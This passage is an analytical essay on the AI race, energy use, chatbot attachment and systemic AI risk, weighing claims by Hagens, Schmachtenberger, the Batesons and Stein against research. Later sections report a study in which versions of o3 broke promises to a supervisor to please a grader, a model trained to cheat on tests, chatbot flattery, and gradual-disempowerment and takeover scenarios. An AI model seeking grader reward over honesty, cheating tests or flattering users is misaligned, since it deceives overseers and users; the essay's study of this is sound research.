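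A company might also prefer to race for now even if everyone else offered to stop, because it doesn't yet think the danger is great enough. OpenAI's endorsement, as quoted by thezvi, leaves room for this, since it says the world will need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". Such a company races because it disagrees about the risk, not because it is trapped, so better evidence of danger would do more to change its behaviour than a treaty.

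OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop on its own, at least briefly, after an accident it can't ignore. It is weak evidence that companies would stop before an accident, or stay stopped for long. The pause also fits Bateson's advice to look for warning signals that arrive before serious damage, although two other companies had already been hacked.

In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the labs to work together.

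A law that made every developer wait two months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would be close to the Sabbath that Hagens had asked for. It would delay every company, but none would fall behind another that had to wait too. It has the same weakness as Nehemiah's Sabbath, because foreign competitors could keep working unless their governments agreed to similar rules. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which would help inspectors. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so inspectors would have to watch smaller sites every year.

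Schmachtenberger had used Anthropic as an example of a safety-minded company drawn into the race. Nolan reported in June that Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI while using Claude to speed up its own work. This behaviour fits Schmachtenberger's account, but it would also fit a company that simply wanted to win.

Anthropic's call for an industry-wide pause and Amodei's signature on the July letter are some evidence that the company would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone, but neither required it to give up much. A better test would be whether it supports rules that burden it more than its rivals.

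These events suggest that rivals in a race can at least discuss slowing down. Hundreds of people at competing companies signed the July letter, and their employers didn't disown it. But the signatories asked a government to develop tools and made no promises themselves, whereas Ostrom's players, who did much better when they could talk, made promises about what they would do.

### The superorganism and its energy

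In the 2023 conversation, Hagens was more worried about fuel than about runaway machines. He calls the world economy a "superorganism". Families, companies and states all pursue income, and together they act like one large animal that consumes energy and materials and keeps growing, although nobody decided that it should. He also argues that money makes growth necessary, because banks create money as loans but don't create the money to pay the interest. This doesn't follow, because a bank that receives £5 in interest can spend it on wages and dividends, and the borrower can earn it back.

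Schmachtenberger offers a better explanation, in which growth is a by-product of narrow goals. Each party wants a little more security than its rivals have, the rivals respond, and total consumption rises even though no one aimed for that.

Both men expect AI to speed this up by making industry more efficient. They rely on the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If a new engine halves the fuel a journey takes and people travel 30% further because travel is cheaper, fuel use still falls by 35%, which economists call a partial rebound. Total use rises only if people travel more than twice as far.

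Hagens says that energy efficiency has risen by 36% since 1990 and energy use by 63%. If so, the total output the world gets from energy is about 2.2 times its 1990 level (1.36 × 1.63). At 1990 efficiency, that output would have taken 122% more energy than in 1990, rather than 63% more. His figures are therefore compatible with efficiency having saved a lot of energy. They would show a Jevons paradox only if cheaper energy had caused most of the growth, but the world's population also rose by about half.

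AI's own computing could follow the same pattern. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each year grew 2.5-fold annually, and new chips did 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, the power needed to run each year's new chips would still grow about 1.8-fold annually. Efficiency would slow the growth in electricity use without stopping it. Whether this was a Jevons paradox would depend on how much of the extra demand came from lower prices rather than new abilities.

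The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected that share to roughly double by 2030. A single site that drew 950 megawatts all year would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, as much as roughly three million British homes. This demand is a serious problem for nearby towns and electricity grids, but it is not yet a large part of climate change.

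Hagens and Schmachtenberger would say that such figures leave out AI's main effect, which is on everything else. Suppose a copper deposit costs $9,000 a tonne to mine and copper sells for $8,500. If AI cuts the cost by 10%, the mine becomes profitable and opens. The same software might help manufacturers use less copper, so total copper use could rise or fall. To find out, researchers would have to compare the total amounts that industries mine and burn before and after they adopt AI, because figures per tonne or per product would not show any rebound.

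Hagens wondered why climate campaigners weren't discussing AI as something that could raise carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level was about 421 in 2023 and has been rising by about three a year. Reaching 500 by 2033 would take an average rise of nearly eight a year, so AI would have to more than double the current rate almost at once.

The rebound also depends on regulation. If a government caps a country's emissions at 100 million tonnes and enforces the cap, a more efficient factory can make more goods, but total emissions still can't exceed that amount. Hagens is right that efficiency alone won't limit consumption, but his broader claim that efficiency must increase the damage for as long as people pursue growth doesn't account for such caps.

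### Could a developer serve all life?

Schmachtenberger concludes that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI within capitalism or competing nation states. A safe developer, he says, would need to aim for "the thriving of all life in perpetuity", because an AI serving a narrower goal would eventually destroy what that goal left out.

But what helps one living thing can harm another. Health workers have cut cases of Guinea worm disease from about 3.5 million a year in the 1980s to fewer than twenty, and they hope to make the worm extinct. Between 2011 and 2015, conservationists dropped poison across South Georgia to kill every rat, because the rats were eating seabird chicks. If "all life" means each animal, the rats' deaths count against the project. If it means species, the project was a success for the birds, but the Guinea worm campaign looks wrong because it aims to make a species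 extinct. A developer asked to help with either project would need to know which meaning to use, and the goal is ambiguous.

The phrase "in perpetuity" creates another problem. If every future generation counts as much as the present one, a tiny benefit to each of a million generations could outweigh a terrible harm to people now. Schmachtenberger would reject that conclusion, as would most people who care about life.

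His answer is that all life is not a quantity to maximise. He told Hagens that any single value becomes monstrous when people pursue it alone. Someone who cared only about honesty, for example, would tell the Nazis at the door where the Jews were hiding. He wants people to try to serve the whole while knowing that they will never do it properly. This is an attractive description of a conscientious person. It would rule out some projects, such as a weapon that could destroy the biosphere, but it helps much less with the rats.

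The goal of helping all life thrive is also a poor basis for choosing whom to trust with AI. Any company could adopt it, and by Schmachtenberger's own account a good founding purpose didn't keep OpenAI out of the AI race. He mocks developers who think they should win because they are the ethical ones. A developer who sincerely wanted all life to thrive would find that reasoning especially tempting.

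*Development in Progress* sets a more modest standard. It accepts that some trade-offs are difficult, and asks innovators to identify the side effects of their inventions and address them in advance "as far as reasonably possible". A developer could publish the harms it expects from a new model, including the electricity it will use and the weapons it might help people build. Outsiders could add missing harms, and a regulator could delay the release until the developer had dealt with the worst ones. People would still disagree about how much a river or a job is worth, but those who stood to lose either one could object before the release.

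## Chatbots and human relationships

A developer's list of expected harms could include electricity use and weapons but omit how a chatbot affects the people who talk to it. Nora Bateson and Stein discussed these effects with Hagens in *Hacking Human Attachment*, a November 2025 episode of The Great Simplification.

Nora Bateson sees AI as the latest example of an old industrial habit. People can easily exploit a plant, a mineral or a person when they stop noticing the relationships it belongs to, and she thinks industry has long gained speed and control this way. Ordinary comforts are part of the same history. Houses separated people from the seasons and electric light from the rhythm of day and night, and she says she can't perceive the stars as her ancestors perhaps could.

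Much of this is her father's argument about conscious purpose. She also recalled his warning against describing living things in the language of machines. He thought it harmless to pat a car's dashboard and coax it up a hill, but he thought nobody should expect to replace a family member the way they would replace a distributor cap. She thinks chatbots have led people to make the opposite mistake, treating a machine as if it were alive.

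She objects that talk between people carries much more than words. They also pick up one another's breathing, smell and nervousness, and she calls what a chatbot lacks "warm data". Chatbot users remind her of her corgis looking in a mirror. The corgis see a dog that never turns round to be sniffed, and they get upset because they can't work out how to behave towards it.

Letters also lack breath and smell, yet people have kept up close friendships by post. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 296 students in their first term at university. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a brief journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness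 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. These results support Nora Bateson's preference for human company but not her explanation, because neither group of texters had bodily signals such as breath and smell. Perhaps it mattered that a real person was replying, or might become a friend.

### Attention and attachment

Stein mainly argues that social media captured people's attention, while chatbots capture their attachment. He imagines a teenager who does well in gym class and wants to tell a chatbot before anyone else. Being attached to the chatbot means caring what it thinks. But there is nobody behind its praise, whereas any approval the teenager got for posting the news on Facebook would at least come from people.

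Stein thinks general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are more dangerous than those that play a girlfriend or a film character, because they answer any question without tiring. Most people last experienced that as small children, asking a parent why the moon is white. He says a good technology sends people away to do things in the world. His counterexample is a chatbot that was helping his brother-in-law install solar panels. It told him that only a hundred people had ever asked the question he had just asked. Stein believes the company was trying to lure him in. But a company could produce such flattery unintentionally if it trained its model on people's ratings of single answers and they rated flattery highly.

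Some of the science in the transcript from The Great Simplification is weaker than the argument it supports. Stein said that a chatbot's "I love you" activates a user's mirror neurons. Researchers discovered these cells in monkeys, and they fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another do so. Scientists still dispute their role in human empathy, and Stein cited no study of people reading a chatbot's messages.

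Stein also described a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio who couldn't take a bus or play chess after a stroke calcified her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. He warned that he might be misremembering. The best-known patient with this damage has a rare genetic disease. She has trouble recognising fear, but she has lived independently and raised three children. Stein may have been thinking partly of Damasio's patient Elliot, who kept his high IQ after a brain tumour but could no longer manage everyday decisions.

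Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys bear more directly on attachment. Stein said the main finding was that monkeys raised with artificial mothers didn't die. Harlow stressed that they clung to a soft cloth figure for most of the day even when a wire one supplied the milk. Many grew up unable to mate or care for their young. But infants that had a cloth mother and played with other young monkeys for about twenty minutes a day developed fairly normally. If this applies to children at all, a substitute does the most harm when it leaves them with nobody else.

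Hagens also read out a line from a paper linking AI use to narcissism and psychopathy. Stein remembered it as a study of about 600 students, but the researchers followed the web browsing of 499 students and 455 members of the public for 90 days. The figures appear in beSpacific's *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats*, whose title goes well beyond the findings. AI sites made up 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* reports a clear link with personality among the students who used AI most, and a less clear one among the public. Stein's explanation was that these students were cheating, but the study doesn't show that, or that AI changed anyone's personality.

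### Three claims to test

The conversation combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills by relying on AI | After using AI for a while, they do worse without it than similar people who never had it | They do better work with AI than without it |
| Chatbots displace human relationships | People who receive a chatbot at random then spend less time with others than people who don't | Lonely people use chatbots more |
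| Chatbots damage the passing of culture from one generation to the next | Children who grow up with them learn less of what the adults around them know | Students use them to write essays |

### Losing a skill or never learning it

Stein compares AI to an exoskeleton that lets people lift heavier weights while their muscles waste away. He distinguishes a writer who loses the skill from a child who never develops it.

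The best evidence is about students failing to learn. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without one. The experiment covered only a few lessons, but it suggests that a chatbot's design greatly affects how much students learn.

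A well-designed AI tutor may teach better than a good class. Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group work, and the students learned about twice as much from the tutor. They took the tests right after each lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered a year later.

Evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors in Poland found growths in the bowel in 28% of examinations before they began using AI to spot them, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Stein's own example was satellite navigation. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found worse spatial memory among drivers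 who relied on it more, but they retested only 13 people three years later, too few to support his claim that the skill is simply gone from the brain.

### Time with other people

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closest to directly testing whether chatbots displace human relationships. They assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant difference between the two groups' social lives. But a trial of this size would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), and ten minutes a day takes up little of the time people could spend with friends.

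*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to a chatbot and whether they discussed personal matters, and detected no significant effects on loneliness or time with others. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, but they may have used it more because they were lonely. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare having one with not having one.

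*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* provides the strongest support for Stein's claim about attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points more desire for AI companionship in future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

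After four weeks, the warmer versions had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for social health was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10. The experiment supports the claim that a chatbot's manner can create attachment, but not that this attachment damages a person's other relationships, at least over a month of use at ten minutes a day.

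The findings of Kirk and colleagues support Stein's practical advice fairly well. Before using a chatbot, he tells it to avoid emotional language and the word "I", and to talk like a computer. People in the study came to like the colder versions more as the weeks passed and thought them just as helpful as the warmer ones. A month with a warmer version also raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points, while a single conversation had no clear effect. Nora Bateson recalled that her father, when pressed to define sanity, called it the ability to perceive one's own epistemology, or how one makes sense of the world. By that standard, a product that gradually changes what people believe about it deserves some suspicion.

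Longer studies cover more of real life but are worse at separating cause from effect. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users whose chatbot use at follow-up was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each extra standard deviation of time in person went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two figures gives the drop in well-being associated with heavier chatbot use through less time with people, which is only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with people only at follow-up, so they can't tell whether chatbots reduced it or whether people who already spent less time with others turned to chatbots.

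Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times in a year, so they can say more about the order of events. Of the 2,149 adults who took part, 979 completed every survey, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used chatbots more for company later felt more isolated. Together, these effects would form a positive feedback loop. But average use stayed about the same all year, so any loop was too weak to cause runaway in the group as a whole. Chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection.

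### People with no better company

Many users could answer that they have no friends for a chatbot to replace. One woman in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I don't have anyone else to turn to." Confiding in the chatbot may still be better for her than keeping everything to herself.

Some people value the help. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a user with autism who sees a therapist twice a week described using an AI companion to get through meltdowns between sessions. Another said hers helped her keep taking her medication. But one man stopped both medication and therapy after his companion suggested other ways to manage stress. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romances with AI, argues that the same system can intensify whatever state a user is already in, good or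 bad.

The evidence is better for chatbots built for treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested one called Therabot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen about twice as much as among similar people on a waiting list. Unlike most conversations with companion chatbots, these were monitored by staff.

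AI companions may help people with the fewest friends the least. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from Character.AI. But these users may have sought support because they were already unhappy, so the finding doesn't show that they would be better off without the chatbot.

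Company could still be arranged for people who have none today. Hagens and Stein recommended warm data labs as an antidote, but simpler methods have stronger evidence. In a 2021 trial by Maninder Kahlon and colleagues, young volunteers with brief training telephoned isolated older people in Texas. After four weeks, the people they called were less lonely, depressed and anxious than those who got no calls. Unlike a volunteer, a chatbot can answer at three in the morning. A city with a budget for reducing loneliness could offer some residents calls, some a chatbot and some both, then compare the groups after a year.

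### Character.AI in court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots, including one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Other families later claimed that their children had harmed themselves or died after using the service.

In the main ruling in Garcia's case, in May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge was not ready to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech, and let Garcia argue that the service was a defective product. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit. The case never reached a jury because the two sides reached the mediated settlement mentioned in KFBK News Radio's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets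 For $20 Million* (2026). The case therefore established that a family could bring such a claim, but not that the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The bankruptcy doesn't prove the families' claims, since lawsuits can ruin a company even if it never loses one. Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that they were preserving their right to object, not filing a lawsuit or a formal objection.

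The bankruptcy supports Stein's warning that people who confide in a chatbot are also confiding in whoever runs the company. Character.AI was looking for a buyer, and Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that the attorneys general wanted their concerns settled before the company could sell its data. A sale could transfer people's private chats to an owner they had never heard of.

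### Teaching the young

Stein worries most about what he calls intergenerational transmission, the twenty or thirty years in which adults raise the young and pass on a culture. If schools fail badly enough, he says, a country with nuclear reactors will eventually have nobody who can run them. He fears a tipping point at which most children's relationships with machines matter more to them than their relationships with parents and friends.

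He told Hagens that about 30% of American adolescents had found conversations with chatbots as important as those with people. The show notes for The Great Simplification's *Reality Roundtable #20* cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 33% used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, which measures use rather than importance. About a third of teenage users in the same survey found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. But about four in five users still spent more time with their friends, so American teenagers in 2025 were a long way from his tipping point.

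Nobody can yet test the whole claim, because a child born when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is only four. Researchers might eventually test it the way the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied television. American cities got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare children who had it before starting school with those who didn't. They found that early television did not lower test scores years later, and may have raised them slightly. If some school districts adopt AI tutors several years before others, researchers could make a similar comparison. Test scores alone would miss most of what worries Stein, so researchers would also have to ask children whom they go to for help, and whether they can speak a grandparent's language or cook a family meal.

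Stein wants AI in education to help parents and teachers, or to connect a learner with the right person at the right time. A trial at Stanford supports the first idea. Rose Wang and colleagues gave some of 900 tutors an AI system that suggested what to say next to a struggling pupil. Those tutors' pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was largest, at 9 points, for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

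## How these ideas compare with research on AI risk

Stein fears a time when children will no longer need the adults around them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a time when companies, governments and culture will no longer need people at all. The paper is probably the closest AI research comes to the arguments of Bateson and Schmachtenberger, though it draws mainly on economics, political science and the study of how cultures evolve.

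### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, but mostly because the institutions depend on human work. Companies pay wages, workers spend them on what they want, and other companies make those things. Governments need skilled taxpayers and soldiers who will follow orders. Even a harmful ideology dies out if it destroys too many of its followers.

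AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken all these ties. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages, and letting the schools decay would eventually cut wages by a tenth. The government would then lose £8 billion a year, so it has a selfish reason to spend an extra £3 billion a year on schools. If taxes on AI companies' profits supplied £90 billion and taxes on wages only £10 billion, the same decay would cost the government £1 billion a year, and the extra spending would no longer pay for itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, which depend less on their citizens because so much of their revenue comes from oil.

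Voters could still demand good schools, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion. A government could tax those companies and share out the money, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. People could lose influence in this way without any AI rebelling, "while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals", as Kulveit and colleagues write.

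In Bateson's terms, the need for human labour acts as a governor, and AI could remove it. Bateson took comfort that companies have to use people like Mr Smith, who never entirely leave their other concerns at home. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to officials who interpret a rule leniently and soldiers who refuse an order. They are more specific than Bateson about what holds institutions in check, and they explain why AI might differ from earlier machines, most of which still needed people to operate them.

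They are more convincing about people losing influence than about people losing everything. They doubt that owning shares in AI companies would protect anyone's power, and cite the English landowners who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations. For most people to go hungry, AI businesses would also have to outbid them for land and energy, and governments would have to allow it.

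### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely powerful system causes the disaster. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms from many AI systems weaken institutions until they can't survive a shock they would once have withstood.

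She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers can break in through household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

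This resembles Bateson's account of runaway, because the outcome depends on weakened checks as well as on the final shock. But the story doesn't illustrate that point very well, because an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now so interconnected that a local crisis can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but not why nobody could recover from it.

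*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) says more about recovery. It studies catastrophes on the scale of killing a tenth of humanity, and it separates a hazard from three other factors that determine how much damage the hazard does. Suppose that fifty hospitals let the same AI model order their medicines. A fault in the model is the hazard. The hospitals are vulnerable because they all rely on the model and will all make the same mistake on the same day. Amplification occurs when all fifty then rush to order from the same wholesaler and exhaust its stock. If the pharmacists who knew how to order by hand have retired, the hospitals also carry a latent risk, which does no harm until the model stops working.

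The whole world faces latent risks of this kind. For example, survivors of a global collapse might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the easiest coal and oil to reach. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that some things would be easier than before, since survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities, but they don't claim to know which effect would matter more.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also explain why greater connection can look like greater safety. If someone ties together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, each is less likely to fall, but if one does, they all do. Trade similarly protects a country from its own bad harvest but exposes it to the failure of a distant supplier. Like Schmachtenberger, Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. Their account makes his claim about fragility more exact by identifying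 which shocks a connected system handles better and which it handles worse.

### Earlier scenarios and shared sources

AI researchers have also described gradual scenarios. In a 2019 essay, "What Failure Looks Like", Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, predicted that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they could measure. Society would increasingly pursue those measures at the expense of what they stood for, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Christiano also thought that training might produce systems that sought influence for its own sake.

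Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put more emphasis on competition. In the version he published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually they form a "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers. In 2024 Critch personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control and die out as a result, which is much higher than most researchers would give.

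None of the three recent papers openly draws on Bateson or Schmachtenberger. Neither man appears in the reference lists of Kulveit and colleagues or Kasirzadeh, and Arnscheidt and colleagues mention neither in their text. But the papers cite other people whom Bateson or the metacrisis writers knew or read. Kasirzadeh cites a 1960 warning about machines by Norbert Wiener, who corresponded with Bateson. Kulveit and colleagues cite a different essay by Scott Alexander, about companies that run without people, and Arnscheidt and colleagues cite Ostrom and Holling. The agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had started from entirely separate ideas.

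### What AI researchers already knew

Schmachtenberger and the Batesons might still improve AI research by drawing attention to anything it has overlooked. The best candidates are the society in which a model is used, harms that no metric measures, and damage done by AI that follows its owner's instructions.

AI researchers were writing about the society around a model by 2019, when Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that looking only for accidents and misuse would miss risks that arise from the way AI changes people's incentives. In 2020, Critch and David Krueger urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting, but research on such risks remained patchy. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) is, by its own account, the first study to combine AI, risks to whole systems and interaction between AI agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling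 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to people who have lost their jobs and can't afford to live. Much of the remedy it proposes lies outside the model, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people's needs. Schmachtenberger did not discover this kind of risk, but he brought it to a large audience before many specialists took it up.

Unmeasured harm is an even older concern in the field. Russell had pointed out by 2014 that a system that optimises some variables will often push the ones it ignores to extreme values. For example, a program told only to shorten a bus route might drop every stop. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related problem by optimising a model's answers to score well with an imitation of a judge. As the optimisation continued, the imitation's scores kept rising, but the original judge's scores rose at first and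 then fell.

Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they had the original judge's scores. In a school or a hospital, nobody has a complete list of what matters. Nora Bateson's advice to follow a problem across several contexts could help there, since a nurse or a patient's daughter may notice a harm that no one thought to record. But nobody has shown that a warm data lab finds more of these harms than ordinary interviews do.

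Researchers had also long warned that an obedient AI could do great damage. In 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a detailed report on malicious uses of AI. Nielsen argues that how much power an AI confers matters more than whether a person controls it, because an entirely obedient system could serve a dictator or a doomsday cult. People who worry only about rebellious machines may therefore miss that brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with a rogue AI, could also give someone a new way to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues add that an obedient AI could do damage even if its owner means no harm. Schmachtenberger made both points in his 2023 conversation with Hagens, before some of this work appeared, but the basic idea was not new to the field.

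### How training can produce an unwanted goal

Neither narrow human purposes nor competition between companies explains why a model might develop a goal its developer never asked for. Suppose a company wants a model to write good code, and an automated grader awards points when the code passes certain tests. Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned points more likely. A model whose goal is to write good code and one whose goal is to satisfy the grader will earn the same points as long as the grader rewards good code, so nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do.

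Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in another set these preferences were reversed. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or recognised a test. They then gave the copies a job that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

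The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run with no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

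The trend was similar for harmless preferences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were on average more likely to choose the style they thought the grader liked, such as double quotation marks, over the one they thought users or developers liked. Training made little difference when the model had to choose between users' and developers' preferences, which suggests it had become more sensitive to graders in particular. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

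The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the o3 results come from a single training run. The documents also seem to have made the models reason more about honesty in general and so break fewer promises, whichever set they had read. Because these versions had no safety training, the experiment doesn't show how often the public version of o3 would have broken a promise. The experiment is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader.

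Bateson's idea of conscious purpose fits this result, since the model attends to what earns points and neglects the rest, but wouldn't have predicted it. Bateson starts with a purpose and asks what it leaves out, whereas Højmark and colleagues ask which purpose the model acquired. Competition doesn't answer their question either, because a laboratory with no rivals could get the same result from the same grader. Rivalry might explain why a company failed to check for this behavior before releasing a model.

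Bateson's work on learning is more relevant to AI risk research than his warnings about purpose. In 1969 he described a porpoise in Hawaii whose trainers rewarded her only for behaviour they had not rewarded before. For fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had last earned her a fish. In the fifteenth she performed eight striking behaviours, four of which nobody had seen in her species. She had learned what kind of thing her trainers wanted, as well as particular tricks. A model that learns to work out what its grader rewards has done something similar. But Bateson's account doesn't specify which rule a learner will pick up, and AI developers need to know that to keep a model from learning the wrong one.

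### Claims that evidence could count against

Some of the wider arguments can be tested once someone specifies what to measure. The first and last claims in this table come from the metacrisis writers, and the others also draw on the AI research.

| Claim | What to measure | What would count against it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition erodes safety spending | The share of staff, computing and testing time each AI company spends on safety as rivals catch up | The share holds steady or rises | Companies publish too little to tell, and evidence from other industries is mixed |
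| Pursuing a measure harms what it leaves out | An outcome hidden from a model while the model improves on a visible one | The hidden outcome keeps improving too | In the OpenAI experiment, the hidden score rose and then fell |
| People lose economic influence as AI takes over work | Workers' share of national income, and the share of large business decisions that AI makes | Workers' share holds up and people still make the decisions | Kulveit and colleagues put workers' share of US GDP at about 60% for over a century, nearly all of it before capable AI |
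| Governments neglect citizens they don't need | Public services and civil rights as revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Services and rights hold up | Studies of oil states disagree about whether oil money weakens democracy |
| Weakening a generator function reduces many risks together | Accidents in several unrelated fields before and after a general reform | Only the risk that the reform targeted falls | There seems to be no direct test |

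American airlines are a useful comparison for the claim about safety spending. From 1978 the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, and airlines began to compete much harder on price. Flying continued to get safer, but the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. The government had kept its safety rules, so the history suggests that competition does less damage when every company must meet the same standard.

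The evidence from AI companies is limited to scattered cases. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team never got it. That fits the claim, but a company with no rivals might also have preferred to spend its computing power on products. Researchers could learn more by comparing a company's safety testing in the months after a rival's release with its testing at other times. They would need companies to report, in a standard form, the hours and computing power they spend on testing.

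### Critics and replies

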